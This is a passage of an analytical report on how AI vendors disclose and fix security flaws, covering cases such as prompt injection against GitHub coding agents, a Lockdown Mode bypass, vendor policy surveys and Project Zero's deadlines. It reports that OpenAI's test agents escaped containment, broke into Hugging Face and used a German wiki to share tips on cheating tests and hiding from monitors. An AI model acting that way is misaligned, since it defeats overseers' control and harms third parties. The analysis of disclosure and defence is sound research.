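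In November 2026 another security firm, Alt Security, reported dozens of flaws in software built on the protocol. In *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, Matthews (2026) writes that vendors had released fixes for the five flaws Alt had made public, but many of those it had disclosed privately were still unfixed. Amazon's cloud division had confirmed one of the five in a bulletin on 27 October, telling users to upgrade and thanking the researcher. Alt's cofounder Noa Hen said the flaws came mainly from how developers had used the protocol. She did not blame any one company and praised Anthropic for handing the protocol to a foundation.

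Hen's view supports Anthropic on where the mistakes lie. Her findings also support OX's prediction that developers would keep making them, although at least some of Alt's flaws were not the kind OX described. Both positions can be right, because a design can be defensible even if many people use it unsafely.

### Coding agents, and fixes without an announcement

On 15 April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on AI agents that work inside GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and reviewing code. He and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University had found that text planted in a project could make an agent reveal secret keys. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists the affected products as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent.

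All three vendors had paid for the reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, Anthropic paid $100 and GitHub paid $500. The Next Web could not give Google's figure, but Guan's post, which ThreatCluster reproduces, puts it at $1,337. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, reported that none of the three had assigned a CVE or published an advisory. The Next Web pointed out that people using older versions therefore had no way of knowing about the risk.

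The lack of a CVE number is more serious for tools like Anthropic's and Google's than it would be for a chatbot, which a vendor repairs for everyone at once. Development teams build these tools into their own automated workflows and may keep an old version for months. Their security staff find outdated software largely by checking it against the CVE catalogue, so they are likely to miss a flaw that has no number.

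Anthropic did change its documentation. According to the blog Daily AI Bites, the new text warned that the tool was "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should be used only on trusted contributions. This is more helpful than most risk warnings because it tells users what to avoid. But it excludes contributions from strangers, where a tool that looks for security problems in code would be most valuable. Teams that had already installed the tool also had little reason to reread the instructions.

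The vendors have several possible defences. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub's default settings withhold secrets from some contributions from outside a project, which limits how many users the attack could reach. A detailed notice might also have helped attackers before users had upgraded. And the CVE catalogue suits coding mistakes that a vendor can fix in a particular version. If a new version only makes a model somewhat better at resisting planted text, a CVE entry might wrongly suggest that the version is safe.

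Microsoft's handling of EchoLeak in June 2025 answers most of this, though. Its entry named the product and the type of harm in one sentence and gave attackers almost nothing to work with. It also showed that a prompt injection flaw can have a CVE number, even in a product that customers never install. Because Microsoft owns GitHub, this example makes GitHub's silence ten months later harder to explain.

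Other vendors have also fixed AI flaws without an announcement or a CVE number. Korman's report about Copilot's access logs apparently led to a silent fix. OX's advisory describes a flaw in LettaAI that its makers had patched on their official website, with no CVE assigned. When OX reported a behaviour in Gemini CLI, Google replied that it was a "known issue, no CVE, no fix planned near-term". Nobody can use the CVE catalogue to measure how common such cases are, because these flaws are missing from it.

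### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Researchers at Check Point found that a weakness in how ChatGPT displayed some content let them get around Lockdown Mode, the optional setting meant to limit data theft. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported on 6 November 2026 that the researchers had told OpenAI, which then blocked the workaround on its servers. The article gives no date for either the disclosure to OpenAI or the fix, so readers can't work out how long users were exposed, and it doesn't mention a retest.

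The bypass does not make OpenAI's original statement false, because the company had offered only to reduce a risk, and a flawed setting can still do that. But the name "Lockdown Mode" implies stronger protection. The people who turned it on were likely to be those with the most sensitive data, and they had given up features such as live browsing for protection that was only partial until the fix.

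OpenAI's best defence is that it fixed the flaw once it knew about it, and that users had nothing to install. In addition, the flaw was in the application around the model, where engineers can usually fix such problems completely.

TechRadar's headline refers to access to a user's "entire chat history", but the article mostly describes what an attacker could have done and mentions no victims. Check Point concluded that organisations should look beyond the model and get a clearer view of how their staff use AI. This is sensible advice, but Check Point also has a commercial interest in it because it sells security products.

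### OpenAI, Hugging Face and the German wiki

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Customers did not have to install a patch, but the public depended on OpenAI to explain what its agents had done, how long it had known and whether anything similar had happened before.

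OpenAI gave a technical presentation in early August and published a longer report on 26 August. It also commissioned an outside review by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI risks. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, summarises the findings. More than 1,200 agents had coordinated, and over 700 of them had taken part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible and failed to preserve about 10 per cent of the logs.

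In his letter of 2 September, Casar told OpenAI that the incident was "far larger than your initial disclosures suggested". He also listed earlier dates that had emerged from the reports. The agents had first crossed the company's internet boundary on 26 May, and its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. Each time, the company let the tests continue.

A company's first account of an intrusion can understate it without being dishonest, because companies seldom know the full extent in the first few days. Much of what embarrassed OpenAI in August came from reports that it had written or commissioned, which counts in its favour, but it also controlled what the outside researchers could examine. Kahn writes that they had six days on site and no access to the internal model that was largely responsible. According to Casar, they could investigate only the period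 from 26 June to 13 July. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes the period as roughly a week. On either account, the first breach in May fell outside it.

Most of another incident also fell outside the period. For about two months, OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming, to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had found out and shut the agents down.

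OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that company lawyers had pressured employees but, in Nolan's account, did not address the claim about executives. OpenAI's public statement also left out what the company had known about the wiki and when.

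In that statement OpenAI argued that the episode resembled misalignment cases (failures to follow human intentions) that it had already disclosed. It added that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events, and promised to publish its own framework. This is a reasonable defence of not announcing every incident. A company that tests thousands of agents will see a lot of odd behaviour, and Nolan notes that no US law required OpenAI to report this episode. It was also much less serious than breaking into Hugging Face, because anyone could edit the wiki.

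The defence is weaker for this incident, because OpenAI did not need an industry standard to answer a direct question from members of Congress. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Casar had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. Its reply of 31 August did contain a footnote about "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", but Casar complained that it neither described nor counted them. The answer also mattered to readers of the August reports, because METR had listed as an open question whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

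On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not give the date. If OpenAI filed the report before Reuters published, it considered the incident serious enough to tell a regulator while the public and Congress knew nothing. If it filed afterwards, press coverage may have prompted the filing.

### Comparing the records

These cases are a poor sample of how AI companies respond to reports of security flaws. Reporters have little to write about when a company fixes a flaw quickly and the person who found it is satisfied, so disputes are much easier to find than routine repairs. Six cases are also too few to estimate how often patch claims fail or to rank the companies by honesty.

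Many of the records also come from firms with a commercial interest in the findings. Aim, OX, Alt and Check Point are security businesses, and Brave competes directly with Perplexity. OX's page about Anthropic includes a section on the new protections in its own products. Such firms have a reason to make a flaw sound severe, and they usually write the timeline as well. Their dates deserve more trust than their descriptions of severity, because the AI company has its own copy of the correspondence and could contradict a wrong date. The AI companies' internal records would show what each company knew when it made its statement, but almost none of them are public.

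| Case | What the company said | What happened before or afterwards | CVE or advisory | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, EchoLeak (2025) | It had fixed the flaw before customers suffered harm | The April fix was not enough, and the full repair took five months | Both, from Microsoft | The type of flaw was new, and Microsoft published although it hosts the product |
| Perplexity, Comet (2025) | "This vulnerability is fixed" | Brave found the fix incomplete on 28 July and again after 20 August | Brave's timeline mentions neither | The first fix took two days, and a later one passed Brave's test |
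| Anthropic, Model Context Protocol (2026) | The behaviour was "expected" | Anthropic revised its guidance, and researchers found more flaws in software built on the protocol | CVEs for products built on the protocol | Developers decide who can change their products' settings |
| Anthropic, Google and GitHub, coding agents (2026) | No public advisory; Anthropic added a warning to its documentation | All three had paid for the reports, and Guan published the attack | Neither, when Guan published | Default settings limit exposure, and details could help attackers |
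| OpenAI, Lockdown Mode (2026) | The setting reduces risk at the cost of some features | Check Point bypassed it, and OpenAI blocked the workaround | TechRadar mentions neither | OpenAI fixed the flaw on its servers, and had promised only to reduce risk |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face and the wiki (2026) | It disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July and gave a fuller account in August | The attack was larger than it first appeared, and OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it | No product flaw to catalogue; OpenAI published a technical report | OpenAI commissioned an outside review, and no industry disclosure standard existed |

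## What AI companies' disclosure policies promise

Some of these disputes depended on rules that existed before anyone found the flaw. OpenAI cited an exclusion in its bug bounty when it paid Hacktron, and the Model Context Protocol project had already listed behaviours it regards as intentional. Researchers can collect hundreds of such policies, whereas case records depend on which disputes reach the press.

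### A survey of 264 vendors

For a study that appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Piao and colleagues took their list of companies from Gartner, a market-research firm whose product lists help businesses decide what to buy. They used nine AI categories, from model providers to coding assistants, and had 264 companies after removing duplicates. The sample leaves out firms that only put a chatbot on their website. It also favours established products, and the researchers' preliminary look at smaller vendors suggests that these vendors have done less.

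They then searched bounty platforms, the web and the companies' own sites, and found 168 policies. The other 96 companies (36 per cent) had no reporting channel, not even an email address. About a quarter of those 96 still had a page telling customers about their security, but gave outsiders no obvious way to report that a statement was wrong.

The researchers used headings to sort each policy into up to 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection. Only 48 companies, 18 per cent of the full sample, mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant text from those 48 into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely, scoring 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1.

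The acceptance rates come from small numbers, because the researchers could count only policies that took a position on a given kind of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying a proprietary model | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
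| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Ten of the 14 policies that address prompt injection (71 per cent) accept reports of it, but those ten companies are less than 4 per cent of all 264 vendors. The paper's introduction gives the share for hallucination as 17 per cent, although one in seven is 14 per cent. If one more company accepted reports of jailbreaks, the share for jailbreaks would rise from 27 to 33 per cent.

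The order of the rows is more reliable than the exact percentages. Vendors readily accept flaws described by their result, such as access to another customer's data, but are much more reluctant to accept flaws that a policy describes by technique or as an unwanted kind of answer. A researcher who finds a prompt injection that leaks email would therefore do better to report it as a leak.

### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

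Piao and colleagues call 46 vendors proactive because their policies explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and describe what qualifies. Another 29 mostly add AI products or flaws to an existing list. The remaining eight, which included OpenAI and GitHub, sent researchers to a separate form or address and did not pay for reports sent there.

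The largest group is the 115 "silent" vendors, which accept reports but do not mention AI in their policies. They may still act on these reports. Cursor, a coding assistant, has fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy does not mention prompt injection.

The researchers label the last 103 vendors restrictive, which is a little misleading because 96 of them are the companies with no channel. Only the other seven explicitly refuse reports about AI, and one of them, the bank Nubank, says its refusal is temporary.

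The study also compares the policies with 320 publicly reported AI incidents and with academic research (260 papers according to the abstract, 359 according to the methods section). About 41 per cent of the incidents involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, but only 5 per cent of vendors accept reports of such problems. Vendors also lagged behind academic research. Researchers published the first attack that copied a model through its public interface in 2016, but no vendor accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection, with the software company Asana accepting reports of it in 2020.

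This comparison is the weakest part of the study, as the paper partly acknowledges. The incident database relies heavily on the press, which notices an offensive chatbot more easily than a quiet data leak. Vendors may also have accepted reports of AI flaws under general rules for years before their policies mentioned such flaws explicitly.

### What a policy commits a company to

A full policy states its scope, how soon researchers will hear back, whether they will be paid, whether the company might sue them and when they may publish.

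Of the policies that mention AI, 65 per cent address response times, compared with 31 per cent of the others. Anthropic promises in its May 2026 bounty policy to acknowledge a report within three business days. OpenAI (2025) says in its policy on CVE numbers that it will "aim" to do the same. An automatic email, like the one requilence got from OpenAI, would satisfy either promise. Neither company commits to fixing a flaw by a particular date.

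Payment is mostly up to the company. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes that publish what they pay for AI flaws. Twenty pay the same for these as for other flaws, nine pay more and four pay less. Meta pays at least $500 for any bounty it awards, but it decides whether to award one. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation, and it paid Guan that amount for his attack on its coding tool.

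A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. It appears in 67 per cent of the policies that mention AI and 18 per cent of the rest. Meta's *Terms & conditions* give researchers permission to test under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. If somebody else sues a researcher, Meta promises to make clear that it had authorised the work. But Meta decides "in its sole discretion" whether a researcher complied, and Anthropic keeps a similar power. The protection is still worth having, since a company that had published such a promise would find it hard to justify suing a careful researcher.

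Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose what they find. It also asks them to reveal nothing, not even that a flaw exists, until it confirms in writing that they may. It sets no deadline for giving that confirmation. Meta asks for "reasonable time" before publication. When OpenAI opened its bounty in 2023, it aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of a report, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Its later CVE policy sets no period and has researchers agree a publication date with the company once there is a fix.

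The terms are much stricter for jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe private bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic that require a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need the company's consent to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the need for secrecy until the company has fixed a jailbreak, but they object that the secrecy has no end date and may stop a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

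### How an exclusion becomes a by-design response

When a researcher reports something that the policy excludes, staff can close the report by citing the exclusion. If the researcher then publishes, a spokesperson can tell reporters that the behaviour is expected or out of scope. The company looks consistent because the exclusion was in the policy before the researcher reported the problem.

Anthropic's policy includes a sentence that a press officer could use almost unchanged. Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, has a mode in which it edits files without asking each time, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic writes that this is the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on and is "not considered to be a vulnerability".

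The reasons vendors give for exclusions also resemble their later replies. Piao and colleagues found that seven vendors called the behaviour expected and eight wanted proof of real harm. Before anyone had complained, GitHub wrote that it accepted a low risk "as a security/usability trade-off". Brave pressed Perplexity to fix Comet, but it tells researchers that "issues with models" are not valid vulnerabilities in its own programme.

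The phrase in the study's title comes from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. Google contrasts vulnerabilities, which require a fix, with abuse risks, which "are often inherent to product features". In one of its examples, an app lets people import their contacts to see which friends use it. If the app doesn't limit lookups, a spammer can use it to build a database of users. Google would keep the feature and add a limit, and it offers up to $13,337 for such reports.

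In its original context, the phrase helps explain why Google pays for these reports. Piao and colleagues take it as a sign that vendors are shipping products they admit "can never be fixed, or at least not directly". That reading fits OpenAI better, since OpenAI argued that model security issues are not standalone flaws it can fix directly. Google argues against accepting jailbreaks on different grounds, saying that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be infeasible.

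A company can rule a report out of scope and still see a flaw, as OpenAI's reply to Hacktron showed. Anthropic's exclusions include tricking its employees, which it surely regards as dangerous. So a spokesperson who says only that a report was out of scope has not said whether customers are at risk.

Exclusions can also keep a flaw out of the public record even when the company accepts the report. OpenAI says it will generally not reserve CVE numbers for server-side flaws, and ChatGPT runs largely on its servers. It also won't assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks or hallucinations.

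HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bug bounty, keeps dated versions of the policy, so a reader can check whether an exclusion was written before the report it was used to reject. Anthropic also promises to judge each report under the policy in force when the researcher sent it.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

Many of the same companies had promised governments that they would welcome such reports. In commitments to the White House, 15 companies in 2023 and Apple in 2024 each promised to offer bounties, contests or prizes for reports of weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour, or to include their AI systems in an existing bug bounty. The British government collected separate pledges in 2023. It described good practice as having a clear public process for reporting flaws in models and legal protection for security researchers.

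Google (2023) described extending its bug bounty to AI as a way to carry out the White House commitments. The bounty's rules exclude jailbreaks, although the relevant commitment gives unsafe behaviour as an example of what to reward. Google probably met the commitment as worded, because companies can fulfil it by adding AI systems to an existing bounty programme.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. On reporting by outsiders, they asked two yes-or-no questions: whether the company had set up bounties, contests or prizes, and whether its existing bounty covered AI. The average score was 34.4 per cent, and eight companies scored zero. These figures imply that five companies met one test and three met both.

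The average understates compliance, because the commitment offers the two measures as alternatives and a company could meet it with a score of 50 per cent. Half of the companies had taken at least one of the measures. For the other half, Wang and colleagues found no published evidence of either. They accept that a company may honour a commitment without publishing proof, but that is unlikely here, because people must know about a bounty to submit reports. The White House had set up no way to check compliance. Consumer law determines whether breaking such a commitment could also count as deception.

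At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies again promised to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. On its public page of voluntary commitments, Anthropic points to its reporting form and bounty programmes. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, compared bounties for model flaws at seven companies. All but DeepSeek had signed at Seoul. Only Anthropic was paying for jailbreaks, with rewards of up to $25,000. Google paid for other AI flaws, and Meta only for privacy and security problems. OpenAI had offered researchers early access to models but announced no payment. The institute listed nothing for xAI, Zhipu or DeepSeek.

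### Changes in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that even the industry's leaders are retreating from earlier commitments. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly become more open on flaw reporting.

TechTarget reported that in 2023 OpenAI's bounty page called the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope", with limited exceptions. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems that accepts prompt injection if an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time. This threshold spares staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes an attack that works three times in ten, even though an attacker can try again after a failure.

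That programme still excludes jailbreaks. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its private bounty for biological jailbreaks permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

In May Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid reporting programme and directed researchers to its paid one, which excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. Anthropic later opened a separate channel for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. This channel pays nothing, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may share their findings with other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 over its cyber abilities.

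Google had made its main change in October 2025, when it gave AI flaws their own reward programme. Its managers admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The new scope can still be confusing, because SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injection as excluded, but the top reward goes to attacks that change a victim's account or data, which prompt injection can do. Google apparently now judges a report by the damage the attack can cause, whatever technique it uses.

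In 2026 Google temporarily stopped taking reports about its products through its open-source bounty, according to SecurityWeek. AI tools have produced so many reports that some other organisations cannot keep up, and the Internet Bug Bounty paused new submissions. A company may therefore narrow its policy because it is short of staff, even if its view of the flaws has not changed. Meta's current scope for language models matches what the Future of Life Institute described in 2025.

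### Whether anyone answers

Surveys of policies cannot show how companies handle reports of flaws, because a company with a generous policy may ignore reports and one with no policy may fix flaws within a day. To find out, outsiders have to send reports and wait for a response.

In February 2024 an independent reviewer scored the reporting processes of the companies that had made the American and British commitments. Google and Nvidia got the full 20 points and Stability AI got one. A company that only listed an email address and answered its messages would have scored 17, enough for the top five. The reviewer found every company's press contact within minutes. OpenAI scored 12, although Wang and colleagues later gave it full credit for its bounties. OpenAI may have improved during the year, but the two exercises also measured different things, and a company can run a bounty while handling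 other reports poorly.

More recent evidence is anecdotal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons that Google recommends for reporting jailbreaks and found no way to describe a method or find out what happened to a report. They also suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from replying, since an acknowledged report could later help prove negligence. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of harmful requests, including a request for instructions to build a chemical weapon. He used the address given in the company's bounty policy for such problems and received only an automated response.

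## How software companies handle reported flaws, and what measurements show

In the 1990s, many researchers who reported flaws in ordinary software fared no better than Barton-Cooper did with xAI. Vendors often ignored them, and some threatened to sue. Supporters of "full disclosure" began posting everything they knew to public mailing lists, sometimes with working attack code. They argued that users had a right to know and that vendors acted only when embarrassed. Vendors replied that publishing flaws before a fix existed helped attackers. The dispute lasted well into the next decade, and in 2005 Cisco went to court to stop a researcher, Michael Lynn, from saying more about flaws in its routers.

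Software companies now routinely publish advisories. Several institutions pushed them to do so, and each changed what customers could expect an advisory to contain.

### From silence to routine advisories

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed researchers' reports of flaws to vendors since 1988. In 2000, as a compromise between secrecy and full disclosure, it decided that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Its public notes list the vendors that a flaw may affect and each one's response, so customers can see which vendors have responded.

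The CVE catalogue, launched in 1999, gave each flaw a common number, so customers could tell whether two notices with different titles described the same problem, and which products had it. Two voluntary international standards later set out the rest of the process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor deals with outsiders, including what an advisory should contain, such as the affected versions, the likely impact and the remedy. ISO/IEC 30111 covers how the vendor's staff investigate a report and prepare a fix.

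In May 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency launched its Secure by Design pledge, which is also voluntary. Companies that sign it promise to work towards publishing a disclosure policy and promptly issuing CVE entries for serious flaws. At minimum, these entries need to cover only flaws that customers must patch themselves or that attackers are already using. A company can therefore keep the pledge without publishing anything about a chatbot flaw that it fixes on its own servers before attackers use it.

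### Project Zero's deadlines

In 2014, Google started Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. For more than a decade before that, Google's researchers had let vendors choose when the details of a flaw were published. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019, updated July 2025). Vendors now get 90 days to release a fix. If they release one in time, the team publishes the details 30 days later. Otherwise, it publishes them at the deadline. The limit is seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

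In early 2015, Google published details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* describes the dispute that followed. Google's Project Zero then began giving vendors 14 more days before disclosure if they committed to releasing a fix in that time.

When a vendor says that a report is invalid or that it won't fix the problem, Project Zero ends the embargo and publishes the technical details with its own assessment of the vendor's reasons. The team reasons that nobody needs to keep a behaviour secret if it isn't a vulnerability. Project Zero says that vendors have judged its reports much more carefully as a result. Anthropic acted consistently with this principle when it called OX's findings "expected" and did not object to their publication.

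Since July 2025 Project Zero has also announced, within about a week of each report, which vendor received it, which product it concerns and when the deadline expires. Willis (2025) says the main purpose is to alert companies that build on other companies' code and have to pass the fix on. He concedes that the announcement may bring vendors unwelcome attention for flaws that only they can fix. Flaws in most hosted chatbots would be of this kind. Chatbot users would still benefit from learning the date of a report much earlier than Copilot's users did.

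### How long fixes take

Between 2019 and 2021, Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its 90-day rule, and vendors had fixed 351 of them when Schoen (2022) analysed the results. The average time to a fix fell from 67 days in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. Over the three years, Linux developers averaged 25 days, Google 44, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. Schoen suspects that Microsoft's monthly update schedule slowed its fixes. He also warns that the samples are small and that the averages may shift simply because researchers choose different targets.

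A flaw can be called "fixed" when developers publish corrected code or when users can get a version that includes it. Developers of WebKit, the engine inside Apple's browser, took about 12 days on average to publish corrected code, but users waited another 61 days for a version that included it. Companies that host their own AI products largely avoid this second delay.

Google Project Zero's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, listed 57 fixed flaws for 2026 as of its 3 November update. Vendors took an average of 48 days to fix them. That average leaves out the slowest cases because it excludes flaws that vendors have not yet fixed. Six other flaws had passed their deadlines without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. Two of the Pixel flaws had been open for 231 days. The tracker gives a date when a fix is known to have reached a user's device for only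 11 of the 57 fixed flaws.

No AI company publishes anything comparable about flaws in its own models. Customers can see from the tracker that Google has missed deadlines set by its own team, but they can only guess from scattered press reports how long OpenAI or Perplexity usually takes to fix a flaw.

### Whether publication speeds up patching

Project Zero believes that its deadlines work. It saw one vendor respond 40 per cent faster over seven years, and another release updates twice as often. But a lot else changed in those years, and the team has no comparison group of vendors without a deadline. Schoen admits that vendors may also give Project Zero's reports special treatment, because they trust the team and know that it will publish.

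Another of the team's figures gives a little more support to the idea that vendors plan their work around the deadline. Since the extension became available in February 2015, vendors had failed to fix 298 of 1,927 flaws by day 90, but they fixed 238 of those within the next 14 days. This could also mean that difficult fixes tend to take about three months.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used better data to estimate how publishing a flaw affected patching. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities. Their hazard model estimates how likely a vendor is to release a patch at a given moment if it hasn't done so already. Unlike a simple average of fix times, it can include flaws that were still unpatched when the data ended.

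They found that publication raised this likelihood by a factor of nearly two and a half. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), put the increase at 137 per cent, a factor of 2.37, and calculated that immediate publication brought a patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also moved faster on severe flaws and on those that CERT/CC handled. The CERT/CC result suggests that a trusted intermediary, as well as pressure, can speed up patching.

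The main weakness is that flaws were not selected for publication at random. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) shows this problem in 2001–2003 data shared by Arora and colleagues. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to patch published flaws than flaws known only to them. The blogger's explanation is that researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first.

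After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger concludes that private reports took 35 per cent longer to fix, although he calls the quality of his model "very poor". He also seems to have misread the model, which estimates how quickly patches arrive, so a positive figure for private reports means that vendors fixed them sooner. At the average severity he uses, his estimates imply that private reports got faster fixes in 2001 and 2002 and slower ones in 2003. His post shows why selection effects need attention, but it neither confirms nor refutes the published result.

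Arora and colleagues got consistent results from a second public dataset. Publication probably sped up patching in the early 2000s, by an uncertain amount, for software that customers installed themselves. The study is weaker evidence about the threat of publication, because it measured what vendors did once a flaw was public. Neither the study nor Project Zero's averages measure the quality of the patches. Microsoft's first fix for EchoLeak, for example, came roughly within Project Zero's limit but was incomplete. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, presents a theoretical model in which the length of the embargo affects both the speed and the quality of a patch.

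### Whether an AI flaw can be patched

A good software advisory names the last vulnerable version and the first repaired one, so a customer can check the company's claim to have fixed the flaw by running the attack against both. The attack should work only on the older version. This test is harder to do with AI products.

A company can change a hosted model, its hidden instructions or the filters around it without changing the product's name. Even developers have trouble working out which system a report describes. *FLARE-AI* reports that several developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people also use it inside other companies' products. Yet most of the 12 reporting forms surveyed in the paper ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to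 an open text box.

Fixes are also hard to verify when an attack works only some of the time. Suppose a planted instruction succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts. After the company announces a fix, a researcher tries the attack once and it fails. She learns very little, because the attempt would have failed 70 per cent of the time anyway. She needs nine failures in a row before the chance of seeing them without a fix drops below 5 per cent (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). To show with similar confidence that the success rate is now below 1 per cent, she needs about 300 failures in a row, assuming the attempts are independent, and the result would apply only to the wording she tested.

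The case for new norms rests on these difficulties. If training lowers attacks' success rate from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, calling the flaw "fixed" would mislead customers, and calling it "not fixed" would be unfair to the company. An honest notice would give both rates, the number of attacks the company tried and how much they varied. Deadlines may also help less, because they can make a vendor finish work it knows how to do but can't produce a solution to a research problem in 90 days.

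Google says disclosure programmes are not the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

Others argue that a data leak is a vulnerability whatever caused it, because a customer whose email reaches a stranger suffers the same harm whether a programmer made a mistake or a model followed the wrong person's instructions. A leak also usually requires both that the model follows a planted instruction and that the application around it lets the data out. Developers cannot guarantee that the model will resist, but they can often stop the data from leaving, for example by removing a display feature or blocking a connection. Outsiders can test that kind of fix with the usual methods. OpenAI's fix for the Lockdown Mode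 bypass was apparently of this kind.

Flaws in conventional software can also be harder to track, reproduce and fix than the comparison suggests. Cloud vendors have long changed their services without telling anyone, and some attacks depend on timing and often fail. Project Zero has seen first patches that were incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability.

The second position is more convincing for leaks. Even if prompt injection remains unsolved in models, a vendor should still treat a particular route by which data can leave its product as a vulnerability, with a number and a date. The argument for new norms is stronger where no data crosses a boundary, such as when a model flatters its users or gives dangerous advice. In those cases there may be no route to close, and people may disagree about whether the behaviour is a flaw.

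### Attempts to adapt the rules

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* dated August 2026. It classes a flaw as a security vulnerability only if the flaw is reproducible, people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious users could soon use it to cause concrete harm, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Transluce generally tells the developer about such flaws first and waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to wait longer.

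It calls most other problems, including flattery, manipulation and hate speech, behavioural flaws. It decides case by case whether to give the developer any notice of these, considering whether the developer is likely to fix the flaw in the time available and whether publishing would help consumers choose safer products.

A company could abuse the condition about a feasible fix by arguing that prompt injection is unsolved and so no prompt injection is a vulnerability. Transluce partly prevents this by including conventional threats to confidentiality, which would cover most leaks. Under its policy, a developer also gains little from calling a flaw unfixable, because Transluce may then publish without warning, much as Project Zero does after a vendor refuses to act. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, as security vulnerabilities.

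Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house for jailbreaks, modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports all year, grade them against one published standard, and notify every affected company at once, under an embargo with an end date. It would then help the researcher publish. It would also release statistics on how long each company took to fix its models, which might become AI's closest equivalent to Project Zero's tracker.

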